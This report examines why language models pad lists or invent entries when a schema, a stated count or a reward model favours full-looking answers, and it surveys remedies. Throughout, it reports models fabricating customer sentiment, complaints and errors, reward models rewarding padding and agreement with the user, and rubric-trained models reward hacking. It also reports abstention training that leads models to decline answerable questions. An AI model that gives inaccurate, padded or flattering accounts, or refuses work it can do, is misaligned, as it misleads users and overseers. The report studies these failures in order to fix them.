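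The type of field mattered in another of Usman's tests, which used 20 support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20. It never invented a quote, instead writing something like "no quote available" in the text field. When a list of complaints had a minimum length, it invented complaints in only three tickets. Usman classes both fixed options and lists with a minimum length as fields that leave no room for a disclaimer, but three in 20 suggests that a list of free text leaves some.

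Prompt instructions did not always stop models from inventing content for required fields. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no data on reactions. When the fields were required, this made no difference for GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models. Phi-4 went from inventing a reaction every time to returning `null` in every field, and Opus had mostly avoided inventing one even without the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model for this comparison.

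Honesty on one type of document also did not reliably predict honesty on another. Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction for 90% of the posts, but refused to fill in any of the 20 tickets. It filled in every ticket field correctly when Usman supplied the transcript, so it wasn't simply being cautious about tickets. The difference may be because attributing words to a particular customer seems more serious than describing a crowd, or because the ticket format required a word-for-word quote, which made the fabrication more obvious. In either case, good results on emails would not show that a model handles receipts or case reports well.

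Opus sometimes answered the tickets with valid JSON in its own format, giving the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still breaks a program that expects the original fields, but the program's developer can recognise and handle it. It is better to put such an option in the schema from the start.

Enforcing a format is not necessarily harmful in itself. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared three models with and without enforcement, and the accuracy of the extracted values changed by between −0.007 and +0.033. It also found that all 21 models it tested produced valid JSON over 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Checking that the JSON is valid therefore doesn't show whether the list is correct.

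### Telling a model how many errors to find

A count stated in plain language can have a similar effect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, introduced *ErrorBench*, a set of 123 short passages by learners of English. A human annotator found three to seven errors in each. Yang gave the passages to six models with five different prompts. One asked whether there were any errors, one said that there were some, and the other three each gave an exact number, which was either correct, two too high or two too low.

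The high and low numbers differed by four. The table shows how far this moved the number of errors that each model reported.

| Model | Change in reported errors | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.14 | 4% |

When the stated number of errors was too high, the GPT and Claude models reported exactly that number in 93% to 100% of their replies. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o first reported only one, that "theirselves" should be "themselves". When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added four about spaces that weren't there and one about an article, but found none of the other three errors.

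A low count had the opposite effect. For another passage with four errors, Haiku reported 11 when given no count and two when told there were two. Some of the 11 may have been real errors that the annotator missed, but a stated count can clearly make a model omit true items as well as add false ones.

The stated count hardly changed how many errors the Gemini models reported, but they reported two to three too few under every prompt. Yang could not separate resistance to the count from a general tendency to report few errors.

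Saying only that the text had errors had a much smaller effect. It added about 0.6 errors to the average for GPT-5.4 and Haiku, and made no statistically significant difference for the other four models. All the passages had errors, so the study doesn't show what happens when the user says there are errors but there are none.

Telling the models the true number of errors helped them report the right number much more than it helped them find the right errors. For 83 of the passages, Yang also asked for a corrected version to check whether the models had fixed the right words. Giving the true count raised the score for reporting the right number by 0.22 on average, but the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many without a count and almost exactly the right number with one, but in the main test the errors it described overlapped with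 the annotator's no better than before. Putting the true count in a test prompt gives the model part of the answer, so a builder who does this should at least score the listed items, not only their number.

### One sentence about missing information

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), the fix was a short addition to the prompt. The study is a pilot with 30 cases, in which a user asks a three-part question and the supplied material covers only some of the parts. For example, a user might ask about a visa health charge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered, when the material has no information on the second part. Mohammadi ran each case five times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

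With no instruction on how to use the material, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the missing parts and Llama on 90%. When Mohammadi told the models to "answer only from the reference material" and to say when it did not cover a part, Haiku's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. Llama withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered, up from 1%, while Haiku withheld none.

The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, the material said that many job websites prohibit bots, and a model turned this into a flat "No". The measured rate of these errors depended on the judge. With Haiku as the judge, the two models added an unsupported claim to 2% and 8% of the covered parts, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%. The rates for missing parts depended less on the judge, and were still only 2% and 9% with Sonnet.

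This was a small study by one researcher, who wrote the cases and checked the judge's labels himself, and it tested missing answers rather than empty lists. Still, the sentence worked far better than the instruction in *PhantomFill*, probably in part because the models could answer in prose, where they could write "the material doesn't say". "Fewer is fine" also worked when the models were able to return fewer items than the minimum. An instruction to be honest seems to work only if the output format lets the model follow it.

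### Is padding just obedience?

A developer who writes `minItems: 3` has asked for at least three entries, so it seems unfair to blame a model for supplying them. A program might fail if it gets fewer. Instruction-following benchmarks also reward reaching a stated count, so training for high scores on them may encourage the same behaviour.

Barali and Paudel accepted part of this objection. A true list could not satisfy both the schema's minimum and the instruction "List all the requests", so they gave priority to the instruction. Their main reason was that the instruction concerns the document in hand, while a developer writes the schema once, before seeing any document. They also argued that a short list is correct data, while a padded one is wrong but still passes every format check. If the minimum took priority, even invented entries would count as correct.

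In their view, the choice affects only whether a longer list counts as a failure, because the measured change in length is the same either way. That seems right, but the objection is stronger for some results than for others.

Obedience largely explains what happens under an enforced minimum, where the model can't return a shorter list, and after a retry, where the message includes an instruction to correct the list. It may also explain *ErrorBench*, though Yang says his design can't distinguish obedience from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In all these cases, the person who wrote the request should fix the request before anyone retrains the model.

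Obedience to the request explains much less of the other errors. A list of one satisfies "up to three", but that wording still increased over-counting. In *PhantomFill*, "insufficient evidence" was a valid answer, but the open-weight models mostly didn't use it. Most importantly, 34.5% of the lists in *Padding to k* were too long even when the request contained no count. Removing the minimum lowers the over-count rate from 55.4% to that level, and the remaining over-counting needs a different remedy.

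A model can follow instructions without misleading anyone. If the minimum is three and the document contains only one request, the model could list that request and mark the other two places "N/A", or return the one request and say that there were no more. When a minimum was shown, only 5.6% of outputs indicated that the list was short without also padding it. A developer who wants that behaviour should say which rule takes priority when the document has too few items, then test the model on that conflict.

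### A checklist for request and schema authors

- Ask for "all the requests, if there are any", and leave out the number unless you have counted. If you only want to limit the length, use a maximum and check how many true items it costs.
- Remove `minItems` from any list whose length depends on the document, starting with `minItems: 1`. Keep the list itself as a required field, so that the model has to return `[]` and can't leave the field out.
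- Allow `null` or "insufficient evidence" for every required single value, especially a choice from fixed options. Then measure how often your model uses it on inputs that lack the answer.
- Add a separate text field for notes, such as an attachment that did not open, so that the model doesn't have to put them in the list.
- Tell the model to use only the supplied material and to return an empty list if nothing qualifies. Check the number of missed items before and after you add this.
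- If a minimum has to stay, leave it unenforced and say that fewer items are fine. Test this separately for each model.
- Retry replies with broken JSON, but accept lists that are merely short. Look at the default settings of any library that validates replies, since it may add a retry that you did not write.
- Run the test set through the whole product, with its real schema, validator and reasoning setting. Run it again with a plain request and no minimum, because padding that appears only in the first run comes from the format.

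## How reward models favour full-looking lists

Even with better requests and formats, models still pad lists when nobody has asked for a particular number of items. One likely cause is the reward model. If it scores a padded list above an honest "none", training will push the assistant towards padding, however clear the request is.

### How comparisons become scores

A reward model learns from judgements of which of two replies is better. The usual method, the *Bradley-Terry model*, converts the replies' scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that reply A is better than reply B:

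P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The predicted probability that one answer is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for truth. Suppose raters choose the true reply in 73% of pairs where both replies look equally complete, and the fuller-looking reply in 82% of pairs where both are equally true. If *p* is the share of choices that favour a feature, the best-fitting bonus for that feature is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.0 for truth and 1.5 for looking complete. When the task is to list the requests in a thank-you note that contains none, the correct answer "none" then scores 1.0 and a padded list scores 1.5. The reward model's predicted probability that a rater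 will choose the padded list is therefore 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62.

A reward model can learn to favour fuller lists even when its raters are careful. If an email contains several requests, the fuller list is usually better because it includes more of them. When the training data consists mostly of such emails, few examples teach the model to stop favouring fuller lists when there is nothing to list.

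In real preference data, the preferred replies also tend to be longer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 human votes on chatbot replies and found that the preferred replies averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In the test data used by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the preferred reply was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that always chose the longer reply would be right 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also found that reward rose most steeply with length among short replies and levelled off among longer ones. A few extra words may therefore raise the reward most when the reply is as short as "none".

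Even a small lead can have a large effect on the assistant. Developers usually use a penalty of strength β to limit how far reinforcement learning can move an assistant from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, a lead of Δr multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(Δr/β). Suppose the assistant initially answers "none" to the thank-you note 90% of the time and pads the other 10%. With a lead of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the odds of padding rise by a factor of about 148, so the assistant pads 94% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but a reward model that prefers padding only 62% of the time can produce an assistant that pads far more often.

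### Bias towards lists and length

Zhang and colleagues tested for format bias by taking replies that contained a list, bold text or another feature and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a list in 76% of pairs and the one with bold text in 90%. Six open-weight judges and reward models preferred the list in 50% to 94% of pairs.

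They also measured how little biased data it takes to create this preference. After they removed all the examples with lists from a training set, the reward model preferred lists in 51% of pairs. They then added pairs in which the version with a list was always marked as better. The preference rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. A few careless judgements of lists might therefore matter even in a large dataset.

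These models are now old. The experiment also changed only the format of each reply, so a preference for bullet points could favour a bulleted "None" as much as a bulleted list of false requests.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length could outweigh correctness in five reward models, four of them recent. For each school maths question in a set, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171. They then repeated the comparison with the correct answer expanded to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

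In a separate test on four sets of questions, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The last column shows how much less often each reward model then preferred the correct answer to a wrong one stated directly.

| Reward model | Chose the correct answer when concise | Chose the correct answer when long | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
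| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

DeBERTa had the familiar bias towards long answers, but the four newer models favoured short ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

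On a broader benchmark, the newer models still tended to give longer replies higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, although some of those replies may have been better. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task, so a result from maths can't settle whether a reward model will favour short lists or long ones.

### How a reward model might score "none"

No one seems to have published a direct test of how reward models or AI judges score "none found", "I don't know" or a correct one-item list against a padded list. The nearest evidence is about hedged answers and judges that favour detail.

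The results on hedging suggest that reward models may penalise some honest reports of finding nothing. For example, "I found no requests in the body, but the attachment did not open" may score lower than the short, confident "This email contains no requests" because it admits a limit. Training could then teach the assistant to claim that there are no requests when it has not finished looking. The evidence is indirect, because the hedged responses that Fein and colleagues tested still gave an answer, unlike "I don't know".

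They also found that reward models often favour replies that agree with the user. The models preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it, even on questions where they normally ranked the right answer first. Someone who writes "find the three mistakes" has suggested that there are three. No one has tested whether reward models treat that as an opinion to agree with, but an audit could easily check.

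AI judges can also favour detail for its own sake. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases in AI judges automatically, calls this *completeness bias* and lists it among the biases it found in Mistral-7B. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests how much it can reduce accuracy. The judges chose between two answers to a question about an image. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when it was wrong in half of them.

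If those accuracies were 65% and 52%, for example, the judges would have been right on about 88% of the pairs where the more informative answer was correct and only 16% of the pairs where it was wrong. When the correct list is empty, the reply that looks more informative is usually wrong, so a judge with good average accuracy could still grade empty lists very poorly.

### Rubrics that pay for coverage

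Some developers replace the single overall score with a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good reply should contain. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. As with grading by recall, there may be no penalty for extra content.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified the criteria for 500 prompts in a widely used collection. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required a judge to verify correctness, or required something to be absent, carried 8.6%.

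They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rubrics on medical questions, using a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judge was mostly applying the rubric correctly, so a better judge would not fix this.

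Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to fix the reward instead. Their method, FORK, splits a reply into sentences and counts a sentence towards precision only if it is both true and needed to meet the rubric. Sentences that address the same criterion share one point of credit equally, so repetition lowers the credit for each sentence. The reward is an F-score that combines this precision with coverage of the rubric. The table shows the results for the same base model on medical questions.

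| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Length (original = 1) | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no rubric training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The judge's two general criteria required true claims and "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". They barely helped, probably because they were only two among many. Adding "do not pad" to a long rubric should have a similarly small effect.

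The preference figures are less reliable than the others because they depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When those instructions changed, one variant of the method went from beating the original model on 20.7% of prompts to beating it on 88.6%. But the changes in precision and length are large enough to show the effect of rewarding coverage alone.

Rubrics can also fail when the correct list is empty. If each item in the correct list becomes a criterion, an email with no requests has no criteria, and coverage is 0/0. The rubric then needs an explicit criterion such as "says that there are no requests".

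A rubric that rewards the correct empty answer may still favour a padded list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, a reply can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose an assistant is asked to list the requests in a message that has none. The rubric gives a weight of 3 to saying that there are no requests, and a weight of 1 to each of four easy criteria, such as naming the sender and using clear headings. A bare "none" scores 3/7, or 0.43, while a padded list that meets all four easy criteria scores 4/7, or 0.57. Adding a criterion worth −3 for listing anything that is not a request would lower the padded list's score to 1/7, or 0.14.

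### Why a bonus for brevity is not enough

Subtracting points for length, the obvious fix, penalises true entries as much as false ones. In the invented example, suppose every list gets the same 1.5 for looking complete, however many entries it has. For the thank-you note, a list with one false entry scores 1.5 and a correct "none" scores 1.0, so the penalty must exceed 0.5 per entry for "none" to win. For a long email with five requests, a correct list earns 2.5 before the penalty and less than zero after it. An incorrect "none" scores zero, so it beats the correct list.

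Real penalties involve similar trade-offs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of a reward model called FsfairX. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better reply was shorter and fell from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. That trade-off seems worthwhile, but a more elaborate length correction caused a much larger loss on another benchmark. Accuracy there rose from 49.8% to 80.1% where the better reply had the plainer style but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% where it had the more polished one.

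A penalty can also shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a current reward model and three strengths of length penalty, including none. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
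| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty caused the damage.

The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words and earns little reward, so it is easy to cut. An assistant trained this way to give short lists might drop "the attachment did not open, so I have not checked it" before dropping a false entry. That is a guess, since the experiment did not include lists.

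Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. Such a test measures how the reward model scores those replies, but training may lead the assistant to write very different ones. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

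*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a later attempt to correct several biases together. It learns how a reward model's internal activity reflects attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It then adjusts the final layer, which turns that activity into a score, to reduce the influence of the attributes that matter most in a new dataset. It doesn't retrain the model or require labels showing which replies are better.

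Across five reward models, the version that combines several corrections raised average accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain was on pairs where style conflicted with human preference, but it only raised accuracy to about chance level. The results after training are more encouraging. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an uncorrected reward model, its average reply grew from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected reward model, the average grew only to 285 words, a separate AI judge rated the replies slightly higher, and sycophancy fell.

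The method's attributes do not include the number of entries in a list or the appearance of completeness, and a padded list need not be especially long or polished. Liu and colleagues' main training results also leave out stated confidence, which rose under the length penalty. The method might help with padding, but someone would have to add an attribute for it and test the result on lists.

### An audit with matched pairs

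No one seems to have directly tested how reward models treat short and empty lists, so a developer who wants to know will have to run the test. It should use documents with known numbers of true items, including matched pairs in which only one document contains a request. For each document, the developer writes replies that vary in truth, length and format, changing one of these at a time.

The table shows eight replies to an email that says, "Thank you for sending me the slides before Friday. I showed them to the board."

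| Length and format | Honest | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Short prose | "The email contains no requests." | "The email asks for the slides." |
| Short list | "• Requests: none" | "• Request: the slides" |
| Long prose | "The email thanks you for the slides and says the board saw them. It contains no requests." | "The email thanks you for the slides and says the board saw them. It asks for the slides." |
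| Long list | "• Topic: slides shown to the board • Requests: none" | "• Topic: slides shown to the board • Request: the slides" |

The long replies add a true summary rather than more requests, because any extra request listed for an email that contains none would be false. Measuring the effect of several false entries requires a separate comparison of a padded list of three entries with an honest reply of the same length.

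Four comparisons give most of the information.

| Comparison | What differs | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Honest short against honest long | Length | The long version wins no more than half the time |
| Honest prose against honest list | Format | Each wins about half the time |
| Honest against padded, same length and format | Truth | Honest nearly always wins |
| Honest short prose against padded long list | All three | Honest nearly always wins |

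The last comparison is essential because testing truth alone would have missed the problem. If the 1.5 points for looking complete came entirely from length and format, the invented reward model would score the honest reply higher whenever the two replies matched in both, and the padded list higher whenever length and format favoured it.

The developer should repeat the comparisons on the twin that contains a request, where "none" is wrong. A reward model that picks "none" for both twins is biased towards short answers or the word itself. A reward model that picks the padded reply even when length and format are equal probably can't tell a request from a near miss, and correcting its length bias won't help.

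The audit should also cover two kinds of honest reply that are easy to miss:

- For an email with one request and several near misses, compare the correct one-item list with a list of three.
- For an email whose attachment did not open, compare a flat "none" with a reply of equal length that says what remains unchecked. The second should win there, and the flat "none" should win when the whole email was available.

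*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which introduced JudgeBiasBench, is a useful model for the design. It uses 500 examples for each type of bias and controls for length when testing biases other than length. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 200 pairs and about four with 500. An AI judge that compares two replies directly should be given each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first or second position. Ties can count as half a win.

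Training responds both to how often a reward model prefers the honest reply (its win rate) and to how far apart it scores the two replies. If a model scores the honest reply 0.1 points higher in 90% of pairs and the padded reply 3 points higher in the rest, its win rate is good, but on average it scores the padded reply 0.21 points higher.

The last step is to test the reward model on the assistant's own replies. The assistant writes, say, 16 replies to each email, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The developer then tallies over-counts on empty sets, false empties and missed items in the chosen replies, and compares the totals with those for replies picked at random from the same 16. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two assistants and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well. If the chosen replies are padded more often than the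 random ones, the reward model favours padding in practice, even if it did well on the handwritten pairs.

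## Writing training examples with short and empty answers

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to teach an assistant what to write when nothing qualifies, because the developer writes the reply and doesn't need a reward model to score it highly. But the model also learns unintended patterns that the examples share.

### The target reply

Suppose Dana sends this email, with no attachments:

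> Thanks for the budget. The board approved it on Tuesday, and Marcus is booking the room for the 12th. Let me know if you have any questions.

The user asks for all the requests in it. A good reply would be:

> This email contains no requests. I read the whole message, and it has no attachments. The closest thing to a request is "Let me know if you have any questions", which is only a courtesy.

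A bad reply would be:

> Here are the requests in this email:
> 1. Book the room for the 12th.
> 2. Send Dana any questions you have.
> 3. Confirm that the board approved the budget.

Marcus is already booking the room, the line about questions is a courtesy, and nobody asked for a confirmation.

The good reply gives the result in its first words. This helps the reader, and it helps the model too, because a model writes in order and is very likely to continue with a list once it has written "Here are the requests". But a good opening isn't enough. When Kazei forced a small model to begin with the first words of a refusal, it usually went on to answer anyway. Each example therefore needs the complete reply followed by the marker that ends it, and the training loss has to include that marker so that the model learns to stop.

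The usual training loss for a reply of *T* tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the *i*-th token. Some training software averages over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each reply. An 80-token list then counts ten times as much as an eight-token "This email contains no requests", so it is worth checking which average the software uses.

In every example, what the assistant says it examined has to be true. If all the empty examples include "I read the whole message", the model may learn to recite it. Some examples should have an attachment that did not open, and their replies should say so.

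A near match belongs in a note outside the list, and only if it is worth mentioning. If every example has such a note, the model will learn to pad the note instead of the list. For a two-line thank-you email, "This email contains no requests" is enough. In structured output, the separate text field for notes should often be empty too.

### What "none" goes with

Training examples can have the same flaw as test sets. If most of the emails without requests are newsletters, the model may learn to answer "none" for every newsletter. It would then miss a newsletter that asks subscribers to confirm their address by Friday.

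The wording of the instruction can cause the same problem. If only the empty examples say "List the requests, if there are any", the model may learn to return an empty list whenever it sees "if there are any". Models can react to such cues even without training on examples like these. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option made models abstain on problems they could solve.

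Twins built as they were for the test set remove these shortcuts. If every email without a request has a twin with one, each topic, sender and phrase appears equally often in both kinds of email, so only the request itself predicts the answer. Each wording of the instruction should also appear with both empty and full lists, including wordings that state a wrong count, such as "Find the three requests". In some pairs, as in the test set, one email should contain one request and the other should contain two.

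The training set also needs some requests where a long list is right, such as one for twenty possible café names. Without them, the model could learn that shorter is always better.

### How many examples should be empty

The closest evidence comes from named-entity recognition, in which a model receives a text and some types of thing to find, such as people or drugs, and lists every mention. *GLiNER* (2023) compared training examples in which different shares of the requested types, three in all, were absent from the text. With no absent types, the model found more of the true entities but also listed more false ones. With 75% absent, it listed fewer entities and missed some true ones. The best balance came with 50% absent.

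That doesn't mean half of the replies should be empty, because a text with no drugs in it may still mention people. *KnowCoder* (2024) also used completely empty cases, but far fewer. For a random 5% of sentences, it asked only for types that did not occur in them.

Training on too many unanswerable questions can teach a model to leave every question unanswered. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about who held a position, or was married to somebody, at a given time. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model correctly replied "No Answer" to only 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions. When they raised the share to 50%, it replied "No Answer" to every test question, including the 2,544 that had answers.

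The reward explains much of this. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point and a correct answer up to 2. If a share *q* of the questions is unanswerable, always declining earns *q* on average. Always answering earns (1 − *q*)*a*, where *a* is the average reward on questions that have answers. Answering is the better policy when

a > q/(1 − q).

The threshold is about 0.14 when *q* is 12.4% but 1 when *q* is 50%, and the higher threshold is hard for a small model to meet. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe abstention in the balanced set as a shortcut that the model could learn quickly.

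Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit in this way, but too many empty examples can still teach a model that empty answers are more common than they are. Suppose the correct list is empty for 5% of users' list requests but for half of the training examples. A model that learned the training proportions would overestimate the odds of an empty list by a factor of 19. If a user asked it to list the requests in an email that had a 10% chance of containing none, the model would estimate that chance at 68%. If a quarter of the training examples were empty, it would estimate 41% and still favour listing something. These figures assume that the training emails otherwise resemble real ones.

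Giving a quarter of the examples empty answers is therefore a sensible starting point, and it fits a set with equal numbers of emails containing zero, one, two, and three or more requests. The developer can then try a lower and a higher share and compare how often the model lists requests for emails that contain none and how often it returns an empty list for emails that contain some.

### When "I don't know" is the wrong label

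An older method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), creates its own examples of declining to answer. It has a model answer a set of training questions, then sorts the questions by whether the model got them right. The main version keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" if the model got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each missed question with one of 16 phrases such as "We do not know".

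The variant, R-Tuning-R, made the model much more selective. LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the test questions from ParaRel, a set of facts about people and places, and got 87.1% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered them all and got 66.5% right. Over all the questions, R-Tuning-R cut wrong answers from about 33% to 6% but also cut right ones from about 67% to 38%. Part of the drop in right answers came from discarding the correct answers to the missed questions, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

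*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that researchers still build training sets from a model's mistakes, and it warns that models trained on these sets can decline too often or keep inventing answers.

Relabelling makes sense for lists written from memory. If a model doesn't know who attended a meeting, training it to reproduce the right names teaches it to produce names it doesn't know, whereas "I don't know" would be true. If the model reliably recalls only some of the names, the label can consist of those names and a statement that there may be others.

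The same procedure produces false labels when the model is given the full email. If the model pads its list for Dana's email, the relabelling program marks this as a mistake and changes the target to "I don't know", even though the text shows that there are no requests. If the model finds only one of two requests in another email, the program may also change the target to "I don't know", even though both requests are in the text. In both cases the answer key already has the right target, and the mistake shows only that the model needs practice on this kind of email.

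The 16 phrases make the distinction even less clear because they include both descriptions of the speaker, such as "I'm not sure", and claims about the world, such as "There is no known case" and "There is no public information available". In one published example, a model trained this way generated the claim that it was "impossible to know" where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he is known to have died in Paris.

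R-Tuning also did well on unanswerable questions, including the list request "List the reason why mice can catch cats". LLaMA-13B refused 95.9% of the questions in that set after the main version of R-Tuning, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether the model recognised the false premise or merely expressed doubt.

The reverse mistake is to deny that something exists because the model hasn't heard of it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft items added after the cut-off date of the documents the models were given. Asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and would give 0 points. The correct answer is 4. The models denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to such questions when they had no documents, and in 13.8% after one search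 of the older documents.

Training a model to say "there are none" could make it more likely to say so when it hasn't seen the whole source. The best protection is to train on the same request with a whole email, with an email whose attachment failed to open, and with no email at all. The target replies are then "none", "none in the body" and "I don't know", respectively. A developer who trains on only one of these cases risks teaching the model to give that case's reply in all three.

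### Supervised examples before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already writes. If the model never answers "none", it can't be rewarded for doing so when "none" is correct. Supervised examples can get the model to start giving this answer, but the choice of examples affects which replies reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared three ways of training Granite-3.3-2B:

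- reinforcement learning alone
- a supervised start in which a random 30% of the answers became "I don't know", followed by reinforcement learning
- a supervised start in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, followed by reinforcement learning

The experiments used multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and hard maths problems (MATH). A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Answering "I don't know" lost 0.5 points in the two maths runs with a supervised start, and 0.25 in the other maths run and all the medical runs shown here.

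| Questions | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Medical | Reinforcement learning alone | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Medical | Random labels first | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Medical | Error-based labels first | 47.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| Maths | None | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Maths | Reinforcement learning alone | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
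| Maths | Random labels first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Maths | Error-based labels first | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The maths results show why a supervised start can be necessary. The untrained model output "I don't know" about three times in 10,000 replies. The training sampled eight replies per question, so at that rate only about one question in 400 would have produced an "I don't know" to learn from. Reinforcement learning improved the model's maths, but the model never learned to decline.

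Jha and colleagues conclude that the error-based start did worse than the random one. They attribute this to the share of "I don't know" replies after the supervised step, which was about 60% for the error-based start and 30% for the random one. The maths results support their conclusion, since the error-based start gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones. The medical results don't support it, since the error-based start gave eight points more right answers and five points more wrong ones there, because the model declined less. The test sets had only around 100 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

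Random labels teach a model to decline questions that it can answer. Jha and colleagues also tried them on Qwen-3-4B with the medical questions, and on balance the added "I don't know" answers replaced only right answers. Right answers fell from 65.4% to 51.0%, "I don't know" rose from 7.3% to 21.0%, and wrong answers stayed at about 28%.

Error-based labels don't have that flaw, but the model's error rate determines the share of "I don't know" targets. If a model gets 60% of the questions wrong, "I don't know" will be the target for 60% of them. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting the share to 20–30% for error-based labels and perhaps 10–20% for random ones, but they did not test either limit.

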